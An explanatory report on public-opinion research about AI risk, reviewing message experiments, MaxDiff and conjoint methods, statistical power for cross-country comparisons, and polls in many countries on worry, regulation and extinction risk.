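# Which AI risk arguments persuade people in different countries

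## What a message experiment measures, and what comparing countries adds

To test which arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) persuade people, academics, pollsters and campaign groups show people an argument and check whether their answers to a survey change. Most of these tests take place in the United States, so a campaigner in Warsaw or Nairobi who wants to know which argument works there will mostly find evidence about Americans.

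Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed research on public attitudes to AI for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, using a database of some 1,800 survey questions from 218 studies. They found that attitudes differ a good deal between countries, that there is very little data from the Global South, and that results depend heavily on the wording of the question, the sample and the date. They advise caution about extending findings from North America and Europe to other regions. This advice is reasonable but hard to apply, because it leaves open how far an American result holds in Germany.

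Saying that an argument "works" in a country can mean quite different things. People may already worry about a danger before they read the argument; their views at that point are the baseline. Reading the argument may change their views. Or they may simply prefer it to the other arguments. A study can easily find some of these without the others. For example, nearly everyone in a country could fear for their jobs and name the jobs argument as the best they have heard, yet not change their views after reading it because they already believed it.

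Most of the arguments that these experiments test are of four kinds. The loss-of-control argument is that advanced AI could escape human control, which in the extreme case could lead to human extinction: "Companies are racing to build machines smarter than we are, and nobody knows how to keep them in check." The misuse argument is that people will use AI to do harm, for example through weapons, surveillance or deepfakes: "A terrorist with a laptop could soon get help from AI to make a deadly virus." The jobs argument is that AI will destroy jobs or make them worse: "AI will do your job for less, and your employer knows it." The sovereignty argument is that a country depends dangerously on foreign AI, or that foreign AI will overtake it: "Our hospitals and our army will soon run on software that a company in California can switch off."

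Real messages often mix arguments. For *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion, the research groups Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights recorded a message about workers in which global corporations replace British staff with AI and send the profits overseas. The message combines a jobs argument with a sovereignty argument, so if it scores well, we can't tell from the score which argument was responsible.

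### Random assignment and the treatment effect

A message experiment is a survey in which researchers randomly assign people to see different arguments, or none, and then compare their answers. Suppose 1,000 people take part, and each has an even chance of being assigned to read a loss-of-control argument. The rest, the control group, read nothing or a text about gardening. Everyone then answers the same question, such as whether the government should slow down AI development. If 58% of those who read the argument say yes, compared with 52% of the control group, the treatment effect is the difference, 6 percentage points.

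People who have read a book about AI and extinction are probably more worried than people who have not, but they may have picked up the book because they were already worried. Deciding by coin flip who reads an argument avoids this problem because it makes the two groups alike on average in age, politics, prior worry and everything else, including things the researchers never thought to measure. Any remaining difference comes from the argument or from chance, and statisticians can work out how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

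The 6 points are a net figure. They could mean that 6% of people switched to yes and nobody switched away from it, or that 16% switched to yes and 10% switched away. The survey also measured answers only just after people read the message, so it can't show whether the effect lasts a week.

Experienced campaigners apparently can't guess very well which messages will persuade people, so their guesses are a poor substitute for an experiment. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024) measured the effects of 172 messages on 21 political issues in a large survey experiment. The researchers then asked 1,524 political practitioners to predict which messages were the most persuasive, and their predictions were poor.

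A cheaper design drops the control group and asks the same people twice. In one part of *UK Compass*, each respondent answered questions about AI policy, saw information about how favourably people view AI companies, and answered again. Answers moved towards regulation in almost every segment of the public. But respondents had spent a while thinking about AI by then, and some might have changed their answers without the information. Separating that change from the information's effect would require a control group that answered twice and saw nothing in between.

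### MaxDiff, dials, split samples and conjoints

Several other formats turn up in the same literature. Most of them measure something other than a treatment effect.

In a MaxDiff (maximum difference scaling) test, people repeatedly pick the most and the least compelling message from a small set. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) ran one with 1,063 Americans in October 2025 for *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Every respondent answered 15 questions with four randomly chosen messages in each, and so saw each message a little over three times on average. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and messages about existential risk (human extinction or something close to it) ranked last.

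People tend to give everything high marks on an ordinary rating scale, and a MaxDiff prevents this by making them choose between messages. But each score is relative to the other messages, so one would still come first even if all 18 were useless. There is also no control group, so a MaxDiff ranks the messages without showing whether any of them changed anyone's mind. The ranking also depends somewhat on how the messages are worded. In Trippenbach and colleagues' test, the mental health theme did badly largely because of a single message about AI as a therapist. Without it, respondents picked the theme's other messages as best and as worst about equally often.

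A MaxDiff is a sensible way to throw out bad drafts, but it is weak evidence about persuasion because people are judging messages, not responding to them. There is some evidence that the two go together. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a 2007 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies), found a correlation of .41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitude to what it recommended. But people who already agree with a message will tend to call it effective, and that alone could produce a correlation. The correlation also doesn't show that the message with the highest average rating persuades the most people. A message that repeats what everybody thinks could easily be rated higher than one that tells people something new and slightly annoying, but change fewer minds.

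A dial test tracks people's reactions to a recorded message moment by moment. In *UK Compass*, respondents listened to five messages in random order while moving a slider that ran from 0 to 100 and started at 50. They had to move it at least once every two seconds. Afterwards they gave each message a separate, considered rating. The format is good at finding the sentence that listeners dislike, but less good at showing why they dislike it. When the workers message mentioned corporations that want to replace British staff, the slider fell below 50 in two segments of the public. *UK Compass* interprets this as people objecting to the prospect rather than the message. That is plausible, but someone who thought the claim was nonsense would have moved the slider the same way.

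The dial and the later rating can also disagree. Of the five messages, one about innovation and growth scored highest on the dial after ten seconds (62.5) but lowest in the considered ratings (67.1). Everyone heard all five messages, so the dial test, like the MaxDiff, had no unexposed group for comparison.

In a split-sample test, researchers randomly assign respondents to differently worded versions of one question. This is a small message experiment with the argument included in the question, and it allows a valid comparison between groups. However, a new wording can change the meaning of the question as well as people's opinions. For example, a survey might ask some people "Should Britain regulate AI?" and others "Should Britain regulate AI so that it does not depend on American companies?" Someone who would say yes only to the second may have found a new reason to regulate AI, or may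 simply favour independence from America. The two cases look identical in the data. A follow-up question with the same wording for everyone would help to separate them.

In a conjoint experiment, the most elaborate kind, people choose between proposals whose features vary at random, and researchers estimate how much each feature affects the choice. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports one conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI. A proposal aimed at people's safety or at innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally. Across the seven countries, people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety rather than innovation.

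In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so the aim could not affect the choice. The whole 12-point difference must therefore come from the other 57%, where it amounts to about 21 points. This means that when one proposal aimed at safety and the other at innovation, people chose the safety proposal roughly 60% of the time, a clear but not overwhelming preference.

Every respondent in this experiment read a balanced introduction on the benefits and risks of AI and then chose, without anyone trying to persuade them. So although a conjoint can show that people weigh safety more heavily than the level of government, it can't show whether an argument about safety would win them over. The weights also may not hold outside the survey. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) points out that a feature's effect in an experiment can differ from its effect in the real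 world, even for the same people and the same outcome. Attention is one likely reason, because a survey puts three features side by side, while a voter may only ever hear about one of them.

### Three ways for a result to hold abroad

Suppose an American experiment finds that the jobs argument raises support for regulation by 6 points, more than any of the other three arguments. Saying that this result "holds in Germany" could mean that the jobs argument also raises support there (same direction), raises it by about 6 points (same size), or still beats the other three (same rank order). None of these guarantees the other two. The figures below are invented treatment effects, in percentage points.

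| Country | Jobs | Misuse | Loss of control | Sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +6 | +5 | +4 | +3 |
| B | +12 | +10 | +8 | +6 |
| C | +4 | +5 | +6 | +3 |
| D | +6 | +5 | +4 | −3 |

The original test took place in country A. In B, the arguments have the same direction and rank order as in A, but their effects are twice as large. In C, every effect is within 2 points of its value in A, but loss of control replaces jobs as the most persuasive argument. In D, the rank order is the same as in A, but the sovereignty argument backfires. A ranking alone could not show this, because the argument comes last in both countries.

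Someone who can afford to print only one leaflet needs the rank order of the arguments to choose between them, but deciding whether to print leaflets at all requires knowing how large the effects are.

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in all seven countries preferred safety, but the preference was much stronger in Britain, Germany and the United States than in India. Countries differed more on who should write the rules. Germans, Britons, Americans and Chinese preferred governments, while Brazilians slightly preferred technology firms. The seven-country average favours governments and doesn't show that Brazil differs.

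### The country gap and how hard it is to see

The country gap is an argument's treatment effect in one country minus its treatment effect in another. If an argument adds 9 points in the United States and 4 in France, the country gap is 5 points. Measuring it takes four groups of people, two in each country, and each group adds its own random error.

For a yes-or-no answer the size of that error is easy to work out. If a share p of people would say yes, the share in a random group of n people has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. When independent groups are added or subtracted, their variances add up. A treatment effect involves two groups and a country gap involves four, so the standard error of the country gap (the typical distance between the estimate and the truth) is, with similar p and equal n throughout,

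√(4p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.5 and 500 people per group, this comes to √(1/500), or about 4.5 points. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power) at the 5% significance level. This requires a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is the 1.96 needed to reach significance plus 0.84 so that the estimate passes that threshold 80% of the time. So 2,000 people, 500 in each of four groups, are enough to detect a gap of about 12.5 points, but not one much smaller.

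If an argument moves people by 6 points in one country and not at all in another, such a study will usually miss the difference. Detecting a gap of 3 points reliably takes about 8,700 people per group, or close to 35,000 in all, with two groups in each of two countries. This is more than a single treatment effect requires, because there are twice as many groups and the gap is normally smaller than the effects themselves. Detecting a gap half the size of an effect takes sixteen times as many people as detecting the effect.

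Hardly any study comes near this. *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* has 67,215 observations, or about 390 per message. A survey with 2,000 people in each country, half of them in the control group, could reliably detect a gap between countries of about 9 points. Researchers can detect smaller gaps if they ask each person's opinion beforehand and adjust for it, or if they collect many answers per person, as in a conjoint experiment. Weighting the sample usually makes small gaps harder to detect.

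To show that a message affects two countries differently, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. Finding a significant effect in one country and not in the other is not enough. With 1,000 people per group, an effect of 5 points is statistically significant and an effect of 3 points is not, but the gap between them is only 2 points, with a standard error of more than 3. Similarly, Lundgren and Tallberg found that the preference for safety fell just short of significance in China (p = 0.072), but that alone is no evidence that China differs from any other country. The lack of a significant gap also doesn't show that two publics respond alike. With 500 people per group, a measured gap of zero is still compatible with a true gap of almost 9 points in either direction.

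### Ceiling effects

An argument cannot raise agreement much where nearly everyone already agrees. Suppose an argument persuades one in five of the people who do not yet want stronger laws on AI. The treatment effect is 10 percentage points in a country where 50% already want them (a fifth of the remaining 50%), but only 3 points where 85% do (a fifth of the remaining 15%). The effects differ by 7 points even though the argument persuaded the same share of unconvinced people in both countries. If the unconvinced people in the second country are harder to persuade, as seems likely, the effect there will be even smaller.

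Britain may be close to this situation. In *UK Compass*, 85% of respondents said the country needs stronger laws to make AI safe. An argument that raises support for AI laws by 10 points in another country would have to persuade two thirds of the remaining 15% to have the same effect in Britain.

Researchers usually address this by asking a harder question. Instead of asking whether AI needs rules, they can ask whether people would accept slower economic growth to get those rules, or how they would rank AI against housing and health care. They can also use a seven-point scale, which lets people move from "agree" to "strongly agree", though this scale has a ceiling too.

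### Same words, same people

A difference in how persuasive people in two countries find an argument can be attributed to the countries only if both groups read the same argument. Translation makes this difficult. German, for example, has a single word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. *Security Culture*, a post on a University of Frankfurt blog, describes an outsider's puzzlement over whether a *Sicherheitskultur* is there to protect people from danger or to stop people from breaking through a set of protections. *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a chapter by linguists, compares the English words with their German and Chinese counterparts and finds larger differences in meaning than many people would expect.

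Even a correct translation can turn an argument about losing control of AI into one about misuse or sovereignty. An American who reads that a system is "unsafe" may think of a machine that does something its makers never wanted. A German who reads that it lacks *Sicherheit*, which means both safety and security, may think of that, or of hackers, or of national defence.

A shift in meaning between translations distorts the comparison between countries more when it occurs in the argument than when it occurs in the answer scale. If the German scale is a bit stronger than the English one ("completely agree" in place of "strongly agree"), it affects the treated and control groups alike, so the baseline moves but the treatment effect stays roughly the same. If the argument itself changes meaning, only the treated group sees the change, and its full effect appears as a difference between countries.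 Sovereignty arguments have this problem even with a perfect translation. A company in California is a foreign power to a German and a local employer to many Americans, so an American version has to name some other country, probably China, which makes it a different argument.

The studies also differ in how they recruit respondents. Most use paid online panels, whose members sign up to answer surveys for small rewards. Lundgren and Tallberg used one company, Dynata, in all seven countries, with quotas for age, gender and education. Trippenbach and colleagues combined five panel providers in one country. Verian's *Polling Methodological Note* (2026) describes a British panel that doesn't accept volunteers and recruits only from a controlled sample of addresses in Royal Mail's database, a method Verian calls relatively expensive. For acatech's *What Germans think about technology* (2026), the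 pollster forsa surveyed 2,009 randomly selected German speakers aged 16 and over online. If either of these samples is compared with an American volunteer panel, some of the apparent difference between countries may come from how the panels were recruited.

Random assignment does not fix this, because it ensures a fair comparison only among the people who took part. Inattention is another problem, because a person who skips the argument cannot respond to it. If everyone reads the text in one country and 30% click past it in another, a true effect of 10 points will show up as 10 in the first country and 7 in the second. Lundgren and Tallberg tested attention with a question that seemed to be about news sources but included an instruction to tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". Their main analysis included people who failed this test, and they then checked that the results held without them.

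Quotas match a sample to the population only on the traits in the quota. An online panel in India can have the right share of women and of people over 50 and still consist mostly of people who are comfortable filling in online forms. Researchers can partly correct for such imbalances by reweighting the results to match another population, but reweighting can't show how groups that were never in the panel would have responded.

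## What publics in different countries think before any argument is made

Pollsters have measured baseline views of AI in dozens of countries. Americans almost always rank among the more worried. Results for other publics depend a good deal on who ran the poll and how they asked the questions.

### How worried each public is

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a survey of 25 countries by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan American polling organisation. Outside the United States, Pew surveyed 28,333 adults between 8 January and 26 April 2025. It interviewed people by phone in 13 countries, mostly European, and in person in ten more, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. Australians answered through an online panel. The American figures on worry come from a June survey of 5,023 members of a panel that Pew recruits from random home addresses.

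Pew asked people in 25 countries whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The median across countries was 34% for more concerned, 16% for more excited and 42% for equally both. The share who were more concerned than excited was highest in the United States and Italy (50% each), just ahead of Australia, Brazil and Greece, and lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%).

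The Indian figure is less reassuring than it looks, because about a quarter of Indians gave none of the three answers and fewer than half had heard even a little about AI. Dong, Conway and colleagues (2024) got a very different result for India in *Fears About Artificial Intelligence Across 20 Countries and Six Domains of Application*. They asked 500 people in each country how much they would fear AI as a doctor, judge, manager, care worker, religious worker or journalist, and average fear was highest in India, Saudi Arabia and the United States. They argue that people fear AI in an occupation when they think the work requires human traits, such as sincerity, that AI lacks. India's place near the top of this list doesn't necessarily contradict its place near the bottom of Pew's, since an Indian can be relaxed about AI in daily life and still not want an AI judge.

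YouGov, a British online polling company, surveyed nine Western countries in August 2025 and found that people in the English-speaking countries were more negative about AI than those in the western European ones. In Britain and the United States, 25% had a favourable view of AI and 38–39% an unfavourable one, compared with 37% and 21% in Spain. Only 25–28% of people in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States expected AI's benefits to outweigh its drawbacks, compared with 49% in Spain and 42% in Denmark.

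Publics differed most on how AI had affected job security so far. In Britain, the share who thought AI had helped it was 56 percentage points lower than the share who thought AI had harmed it, while in Spain it was 10 points higher. When YouGov asked about the future, the most common answer in every country, given by 45–66%, was that AI would destroy more jobs than it created. Only 16–27% of workers worried about their own current job.

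The divide between English speakers and Europeans looks less sharp in a later YouGov paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues. The paper draws on surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries, mostly from September and December 2025. Canadians and Germans were evenly split between positive and negative views, while the French and Australians leaned slightly negative. The French were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on the economy. The table compares these results with Pew's for the ten countries in both. The YouGov columns show the share expecting or seeing a positive effect minus the share with a negative view.

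| Country | More concerned / more excited, % (Poushter and colleagues) | AI's effect on society so far, net (English and colleagues) | AI's future effect on the economy, net (English and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 / 10 | −23 | −6 |
| Britain | 39 / 13 | −23 | −10 |
| Australia | 49 / 13 | −10 | −2 |
| Canada | 45 / 9 | −2 | +7 |
| France | 35 / 15 | −13 | −14 |
| Germany | 29 / 17 | −5 | +5 |
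| Netherlands | 34 / 16 | +2 | +10 |
| Poland | 37 / 15 | +1 | +10 |
| Italy | 50 / 12 | +3 | +5 |
| Spain | 39 / 19 | +20 | +18 |

Pew and YouGov found similar attitudes to AI in the United States but very different ones in Italy and Spain. When Pew phoned Italians, they were as worried as Americans, but on YouGov's panel they were slightly positive. In Pew's survey, twice as many Spaniards were mainly concerned as mainly excited, but in YouGov's they were the most enthusiastic public surveyed. The surveys were only a few months apart, so timing probably doesn't explain the differences.

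Part of the difference may come from the questions. Pew asked how people felt about the *increased* use of AI, and someone can think AI has been good for society but feel uneasy about getting more of it. The samples probably matter too. An online panel misses people who rarely go online, and Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI. This would explain the difference in Italy and Spain only if the panel distorts results more there than in Britain, where Pew also polled by phone and YouGov used an online panel. It might, since 41% of YouGov's Spanish respondents used AI at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 23% of the British ones, but Spaniards may simply use AI more.

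*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that positive feelings about AI outnumbered negative ones in 34 of the 37 countries surveyed by Gallup, another American pollster. This seems to contradict Pew's survey, in which concern outnumbered excitement by two to one in the median country. Someone who likes AI but worries about it could count as positive in Gallup's survey and as "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's, an answer chosen by 42% of respondents in Pew's median country. But more than 30 of those 42 percentage points would have to count as positive to reverse Pew's result, so the different mix of countries probably contributes too.

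Nearly half of Germans fear that AI could wipe out humanity, but a majority see it as more of an opportunity than a risk, according to *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), a press release from Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association.

### Who should regulate AI

Majorities in all 11 countries surveyed in spring 2024 favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like), according to *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026). Support ranged from around 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

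People could say yes to that without giving anything up. English and colleagues posed a trade-off by asking whether it is more important that governments regulate AI effectively "even if this slows down the development of AI", or that companies can develop it freely with less regulation. A majority in each country still chose regulation, including in the countries where people like AI most.

Publics differ much more over whom they trust to regulate AI. Poushter and colleagues asked people how much they trusted their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to do so effectively. Trust in one's own country ranged from 89% in India and 74% in Indonesia down to 22% in Greece. Americans were split, with 44% trusting their country and 47% not. Republicans and people who lean Republican were more trusting (54%) than Democrats and people who lean Democratic (36%).

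| Regulator | Some or a lot of trust, median % | Little or no trust, median % |
|---|---|---|
| Own country | 55 | 32 |
| European Union | 53 | 34 |
| United States | 37 | 48 |
| China | 27 | 60 |

Trust varied a good deal around these medians. Within the EU, Germans and the Dutch trusted the bloc most on AI, and the French, Greeks, Italians and Poles trusted it least. In Indonesia and South Africa, more people trusted China than the United States. Even if a Pole and a German agree entirely about the danger, the Pole is therefore likely to have more doubts about an argument that concludes the EU must act.

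### The risk of extinction

The broadest recent comparison of views on extinction is a poll that the London firm Public First ran for Politico in September 2026 in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States. According to the Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az, between 55% and 65% of people in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while between 22% and 33% thought the risk very low or non-existent. *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité* (Loupia, 2026), an article on the French technology site Clubic, gives the French figure as 62.3% and reports that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less worried.

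The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Public First online survey of 2,064 American adults, conducted from 13 to 15 September. In it, 17% called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. The average for "almost certain" across the six countries was 12%, which implies about 11% in the other five. So Americans stand out more for calling destruction almost certain than for seeing some risk.

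The same poll offered a choice between two views. The first was that AI is already good enough and its development should pause (some reports say "slow down") to reduce the risks. The second was that companies should keep building more advanced AI because of the benefits. Americans preferred the first by 48% to 31%. Across all six countries, support ranged from 45.1% to 50.8% for the first view and from 30.6% to 39.8% for the second.

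That is a narrow range, with less than 6 points between the highest and lowest of the six countries. If each country had about as many respondents as the United States, chance alone would produce an average gap of nearly 3 points even if opinion were identical in all six. The gap between American voters was larger, with 58% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 wanting a pause, compared with 44% of Donald Trump's voters.

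The Politico poll was taken at an unusual time. A researcher had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, and Anthropic's chief executive had then called for AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026). News like this may well raise baseline concern. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing worry in Britain after a week of such warnings. Only 26% of Americans in the Politico poll thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction were doing it as marketing, and about half thought they meant it.

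In August 2025, YouGov asked people in nine countries to pick up to three possible causes of human extinction from a list. Only 9–16% in each country picked robots or AI, while 53–65% picked nuclear war. Averaged across the countries, 13% picked AI and 14% picked the bees dying out.

English and colleagues conclude that publics "seem unlikely to consider it an existential threat". I̶t doesn't follow.

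The YouGov question measured how AI ranks against other dangers, while the Politico question measured how large people think the danger from AI is. Someone who sees a moderate risk from AI would still leave it off a list of three if they thought nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic were more likely to wipe out humanity. Some of the increase since 2025 may be real, but we can't tell how much from these two questions.

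Four American results from the summer and autumn of 2026 show how far wording alone can shift the level:

- 27% of registered voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, as Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports from a poll of 3,008 people between 29 May and 3 June.
- 37% of adults called the risk significant or almost certain in the Politico poll.
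- 63% did so once "moderate" counted as well.
- 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September.

The lowest and highest figures are 46 points apart. The first poll predates the September warnings and covered only voters, which may explain part of the gap, but the second and third figures come from the same people answering the same question. The six countries in the Politico poll were only about 10 points apart. A gap between an American figure from one poll and a German figure from another is therefore likely to come from differences in the questions rather than between the countries.

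*Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026), a report on the Protestant news site evangelisch.de, describes a September poll in which a large majority of Germans supported calls to slow AI down. In the same month, Public First found no country where support went above 51%. The gap is more likely due to wording than timing, because Public First presented the case for carrying on alongside the case for a pause, and people agree more easily when a question mentions only the slowdown.

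### Worry and priority

People can think a danger is serious and still not care much about it as a political issue. In June 2025, Seismic, a nonprofit that tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland. AI ranked low among the public problems that concerned them.

GZERO Media (2026) reported in June on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Canada, Japan, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, putting it ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalry.

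AI may have risen up the agenda in those twelve months, but the difference between the surveys could also come from their questions and the countries they covered. People asked about the next five years are more likely to name a problem they expect to grow, while people asked about today's problems are more likely to name prices and hospitals. The 15 countries also include several where immigration is a smaller issue than in Germany or Britain. In the American poll that Jain describes, carried out around the time the second survey was published, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

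In Jain's figures, 27% of voters thought extinction by AI was likely, but a quarter of all voters thought so and did not put AI among their top two issues. That leaves only about 2% who held both views, so most of the 6% who did prioritise AI must have had some other reason, perhaps jobs or their children. In 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues similarly found little strong evidence that prominent warnings about extinction had increased public interest in regulating AI.

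### Worried publics and undecided ones

A more worried public is not necessarily easier to persuade, even when many people in it do not share the worry. The countries where people are most worried may therefore not be the best places for a campaigner to start.

Suppose people's worry about AI runs from 0 to 10, and everyone at 6 or above wants the government to slow AI down. An argument then raises everyone's worry by one point. In a worried country, 60% are already at 6 or above and 8% are at 5, so support for a slowdown rises by 8 percentage points. In a calmer country, 40% are at 6 or above but 20% are at 5, so support rises by 20 percentage points. In a third country, where hardly anyone worries and only 3% are at 5, support rises by 3 percentage points. The treatment effects differ because they depend on how many people were at 5 before the argument, which can't be determined from average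 worry.

Many people in continental Europe are undecided about AI. *Europeans Are More Pragmatic About AI Than Their Prophets* (Dessewffy, 2026) reports that 41–45% of Germans, French, Poles, Italians and Hungarians gave neutral or "don't know" answers about AI's merits in a survey by the think tank Mandate. In the YouGov paper, 27% of Romanians felt positive about AI and 18% felt negative, which leaves 55% with no clear view.

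Indecision is also common in English-speaking countries. In YouGov's nine-country survey, 33–40% of people in every country had neither a positive nor a negative view. Among the European countries Pew surveyed, the middle answer was most common in Germany (53%), followed by France (49%) and the Netherlands (48%), with Britain close behind (46%). The shares in Italy (37%) and Spain (38%) were about the same as in the United States.

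These answers also don't all mean the same thing. "Equally concerned and excited" describes someone with mixed feelings, possibly strong ones. "Neither positive nor negative" may describe someone indifferent, and "don't know" may describe someone who has never thought about it. In France, at least, ignorance seems a poor explanation for these answers, since two thirds of people told YouGov they knew a great deal or a fair amount about AI.

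A German who is torn between hopes and fears about AI has probably already heard the main arguments on both sides, so hearing one again may not change their mind much. Someone who has never given AI much thought could be easier to persuade, but an AI company's advertisement could change their mind back just as easily.

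## Loss-of-control and extinction arguments

Only a few studies have tested whether the argument that AI might destroy humanity changes people's minds. Most participants were American, some were British, and a small number were Dutch.

### Headlines about catastrophe

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest tests, three experiments with 10,800 people in total. Hoes and Gilardi tested a common complaint that extinction warnings distract people from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They preregistered 69 hypotheses, recording them in advance so that they couldn't adjust them later to fit the results.

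Participants in three groups read five news headlines, each with a short lead text. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how lurid they were.

All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. So 86% of the participants were American.

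In February, participants rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this "capability" question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be. In May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be, and in June they asked all three. The table shows how the catastrophe headlines changed the average answer.

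| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February (US) | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June (US) | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June (US) | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February (US) | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June (US) | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June (US) | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
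| Impact of present harms | May (US and UK) | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June (US) | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May (US and UK) | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June (US) | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-values are adjusted because 69 tests would produce three or four "significant" results by chance even if the headlines did nothing.

The catastrophe headlines made Americans rate AI as more capable of causing existential risks, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The effect appeared in two separate samples four months apart, so it is probably not due to chance. It is not very large, at 6–7% of the scale's range. On the ten-point scale, it was only 3% of the range and was no longer significant after the adjustment.

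The headlines could also easily influence answers to this question. Someone who has just read five headlines about AI threatening humanity may partly repeat them when asked whether it could. If the headlines had made people want stricter laws, that would be stronger evidence of persuasion. Hoes and Gilardi asked about AI policy and about signing a petition, but their article deals with the distraction complaint and doesn't report those results.

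Extinction arguments do not seem to distract people from AI's present harms. Americans who read about catastrophe did not become less worried about present harms, and in February they became slightly more worried. Participants still thought present harms were more likely than existential risks. A campaigner can therefore probably use the extinction argument without undermining a colleague who campaigns about bias. However, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, adds that extinction warnings could still distract regulators and funders, which a survey of individuals can't detect.

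### Did Britons respond differently?

Hoes and Gilardi's article gives no separate results for Britain and the United States. The British participants took part only in May, when the capability question had been replaced, so both clear rises in perceived existential risk come from Americans. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, accurately describes the participants as coming from "the USA and the UK", but a reader could easily take this to mean that the main result holds in Britain.

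The only sign that catastrophe headlines distract people from present harms also comes from May, when the headlines lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points. The effect disappeared in June, when all the participants were American. The May result could have been chance, or the headlines could have distracted only Britons. Since Britons were half the May sample, their ratings would then have fallen by about 0.84 points. That would be a large effect for these experiments, so chance seems more likely, but the pooled figure fits either explanation.

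Hoes and Gilardi have made their data public, so anyone could analyze the two countries separately, but the comparison would be imprecise. In the May likelihood question, an effect of 0.36 with an unadjusted p-value of 0.03 implies a standard error of about 0.17. Each country has half the participants, so its standard error is about 1.4 times as large, and subtracting one country's effect from the other's multiplies the error by 1.4 again. This gives the difference between countries a standard error of about 0.33 points. The experiment could reliably detect only a gap of about 0.9 points or more, which is more than twice the largest effect in the table.

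### The American and Dutch study

An older study is the only one to include people from continental Europe. Alexia Georgiadis conducted it for the Existential Risk Observatory, which tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity. *Paper Summary* (Otto, 2023) describes its ten surveys of 50 people each, recruited through Prolific from the United States and the Netherlands.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, both before and after watching a video or reading an article. The three videos included a CNN item about Stephen Hawking's warnings and one by the YouTuber PewDiePie. Four of the articles came from American outlets and three from Dutch newspapers. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

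Georgiadis also asked people to rank the events most likely to cause human extinction. After the video or article, 40% moved AI up the list or mentioned it for the first time. This share ranged from 26% to 64% depending on which video or article they saw.

The study had no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they could tell what it was about. The 40% figure includes everyone who moved AI up but doesn't subtract those who moved it down, so if some people changed their answers at random, part of that change would count as success. The rise in the average estimate doesn't have this problem, because falls cancel out rises. Peter Wildeford, commenting on Otto's post, also warned that Prolific's users are unusually liberal and educated, and that 74% of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

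The study is even less useful for comparing the two countries. Only 150 people read a Dutch article, and any difference in their responses could be due to the articles as easily as to the readers. All three Dutch items were articles, and videos raised awareness more than articles did, so a simple comparison of Dutch and American items would tend to make the Dutch look harder to persuade even if the two publics were identical.

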